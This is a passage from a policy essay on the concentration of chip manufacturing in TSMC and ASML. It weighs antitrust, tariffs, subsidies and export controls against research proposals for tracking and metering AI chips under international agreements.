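Akimitsu's other argument, that merger review cannot "compel a second firm into existence" in lithography, is much stronger. It would be just as true if ASML were American. It is also legal to win a monopoly by making a better product. A case against TSMC would have to show that it had shut out competitors unfairly, for example through exclusive contracts. GlobalFoundries made a complaint of this kind to the European Commission in 2017, according to Reuters, but the Commission did not open a formal case.

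A successful antitrust case against TSMC could still help a rival that already exists. A court might limit the penalties in TSMC's advance-payment agreements, or require it to supply wafers to designers that package their chips elsewhere. It could also order TSMC to license its patents, as a settlement required AT&T to do in 1956. Patents would not be enough, though, because much of the know-how lies with TSMC's staff and in how they have tuned the equipment. GlobalFoundries needed about four years to move one old military process even between two of its own plants.

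Dividing TSMC's factories between two companies would create a second experienced foundry faster than any other remedy. But most of those factories are in Taiwan, and an American court could hardly break up the company against the Taiwanese government's wishes.

### Tariffs and subsidies

A tariff on imported chips would help an American foundry compete. If an imported wafer costs $20,000, a 25 per cent tariff lets a factory in the United States charge up to $5,000 more and still match the import's price. But TSMC's Arizona factory would get the same protection as Intel's. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centres, so the tariff gave most AI companies little reason to change supplier. The American and Taiwanese governments announced a trade agreement the same month. It allowed Taiwanese companies building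 chip factories in the United States to import a set quantity without such tariffs, and the quota grew with the capacity they planned to build. The agreement rewards TSMC for manufacturing in another location, but it doesn't require a second supplier.

Subsidies let a government set conditions that it could not impose as a customer. Companies that took CHIPS Act grants agreed to limit their expansion of advanced production in China for ten years. The US government funded both TSMC and its competitors. Funding only the competitors would have meant a longer wait for leading-edge chips made in America. The government later turned most of its aid to Intel into shares.

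The United States has no lithography equivalent of Intel to support. In December 2025 the Commerce Department offered up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. If the light source works, ASML is the most likely customer.

### Export controls and the governments behind the suppliers

The United States has been more successful at controlling whom TSMC and ASML sell to than at finding alternatives to them. TSMC's factories use American equipment, and its customers use American design software. Washington applies its export rules to certain foreign products made with such technology, which is how it stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including the EUV light source from Cymer, but Washington mostly worked through the Dutch government, which has withheld permission to export EUV machines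 to China since 2019 and in 2023 began requiring licences for some older types.

This leverage does not help an American buyer that needs more chips. Washington can forbid TSMC to sell to Huawei, but it cannot order TSMC's factories in Taiwan to fill Nvidia's orders first or share their methods with Intel. Export controls can also create competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls push the rival country to develop its own technology and very loose ones are easy to evade. China's separate supply chain, which American officials were trying to prevent, is the clearest case so far of government action producing an alternative to TSMC.

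The Dutch and Taiwanese governments have interests of their own. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so each new restriction on sales there has a cost for the Netherlands. The Dutch government also wants ASML to stay, and in 2024 it promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and other improvements in the Eindhoven area, where the company is based.

Taiwan's government owns about 6 per cent of TSMC. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries' need for the island's chips gives them a reason to defend it, an idea known as the silicon shield. They therefore see the dependence that worries American buyers as part of Taiwan's security. In October 2025 Taiwan rejected an American suggestion that half of the chips the United States needs should come from American factories. Taiwanese officials have also said that TSMC's plants abroad should stay a generation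 or two behind those at home.

### Why some researchers value the concentration

A narrow supply chain is useful to people who want governments to control who can train the most powerful AI systems. Ansari summarises the usual argument that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because large training runs need visible buildings and a lot of electricity, and officials can count chips and restrict access to them.

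Chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's attempt to trace 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but for the other 4.5 million it could establish only that about 1.1 million were in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. It adds that developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites, which would make each site harder to notice.

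Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors in such a system could follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They argue that the plan is practical because so few companies are involved in each step of production. Of the eight proposed agreements they compare, six would include tracking of chip production, seven would include a register of where chips are, and three would include inspections of chip factories.

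One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues warn that the bottlenecks in chip production may ease if governments delay.

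No government has adopted a system like this, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Experience with export controls also suggests that having a single foundry does not guarantee control. Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary without TSMC knowing where the chips were going, although TSMC could end the supply by itself once it found out.

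### The April 2026 warning

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter built into each chip to record how much computing it does. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, such meters would become common sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

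Governments can require meters only while they have influence over nearly all the factories that make advanced chips. Ansari expects this influence to fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. A slow programme would finish in about 2034, which is too late in the pessimistic case but early enough in the optimistic one. Ansari bases the dates on rough judgements about how quickly countries under export controls will build their own factories and how quickly training will spread across smaller sites, rather than calculating them from data on factory construction. The order of events is therefore more useful than the exact years.

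The warning applies mainly to China. A new Intel factory in Arizona would be subject to American law, and inspectors could treat it like any other factory. A Chinese factory that could make frontier chips without ASML's machines would be outside the system unless China agreed to join.

### Resilience against control

Enforcing a ban conflicts with securing supply because suppliers at successive steps affect a buyer differently from rival suppliers at the same step. An AI accelerator needs a Dutch machine, a Taiwanese wafer and, usually, Korean memory. Any one of those suppliers can stop production, so a ban is easy to enforce, but a war or an earthquake can also easily halt supply. A second foundry removes that weakness, but then both foundries have to refuse a forbidden customer.

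Making chips in more countries reduces the risk of losing all supply but makes export controls more likely to fail. Suppose each country with a foundry has a 95 per cent chance of enforcing the export rules over ten years and a 10 per cent chance of losing its production. If three countries make the chips instead of one, and their risks are independent, the chance that every country enforces the rules falls from 95 to 86 per cent, while the chance of losing all supply falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent. The real gain in resilience would be smaller because a war over Taiwan could also disrupt South Korea and Japan, and the surviving factories might not have enough spare capacity to replace the lost ones.

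Putting the factories in allied countries improves this trade-off. If three allies each have a 99 per cent chance of enforcing the rules, the chance that all three do is still 97 per cent. But allies do not always agree. The Netherlands restricted its older lithography machines almost a year after the United States introduced its controls, and South Korea's memory makers have large factories in China. Scher and Thiergart prefer to keep computing power in few places partly because fewer governments then have to take part.

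Relying on one government is risky because that government may change its mind. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved customers in China, which earlier American rules had prevented. Countries that import chips also object to letting the United States alone decide who may use them. Ansari describes a proposal that would require several governments to approve certain training runs beforehand, but nobody has designed it in detail.

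Governments can control chipmaking without concentration at every step. If Intel and Samsung became full alternatives to TSMC, all three would still need ASML's EUV machines. Governments could keep a register of those machines and inspect the factories that use them. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment for much the same reason. Buyers would still depend on ASML, but an interruption there would affect them more slowly. If TSMC's factories stopped, the supply of new accelerators would run out within months. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing factories could keep working as long as they had spare parts and engineers to maintain them.
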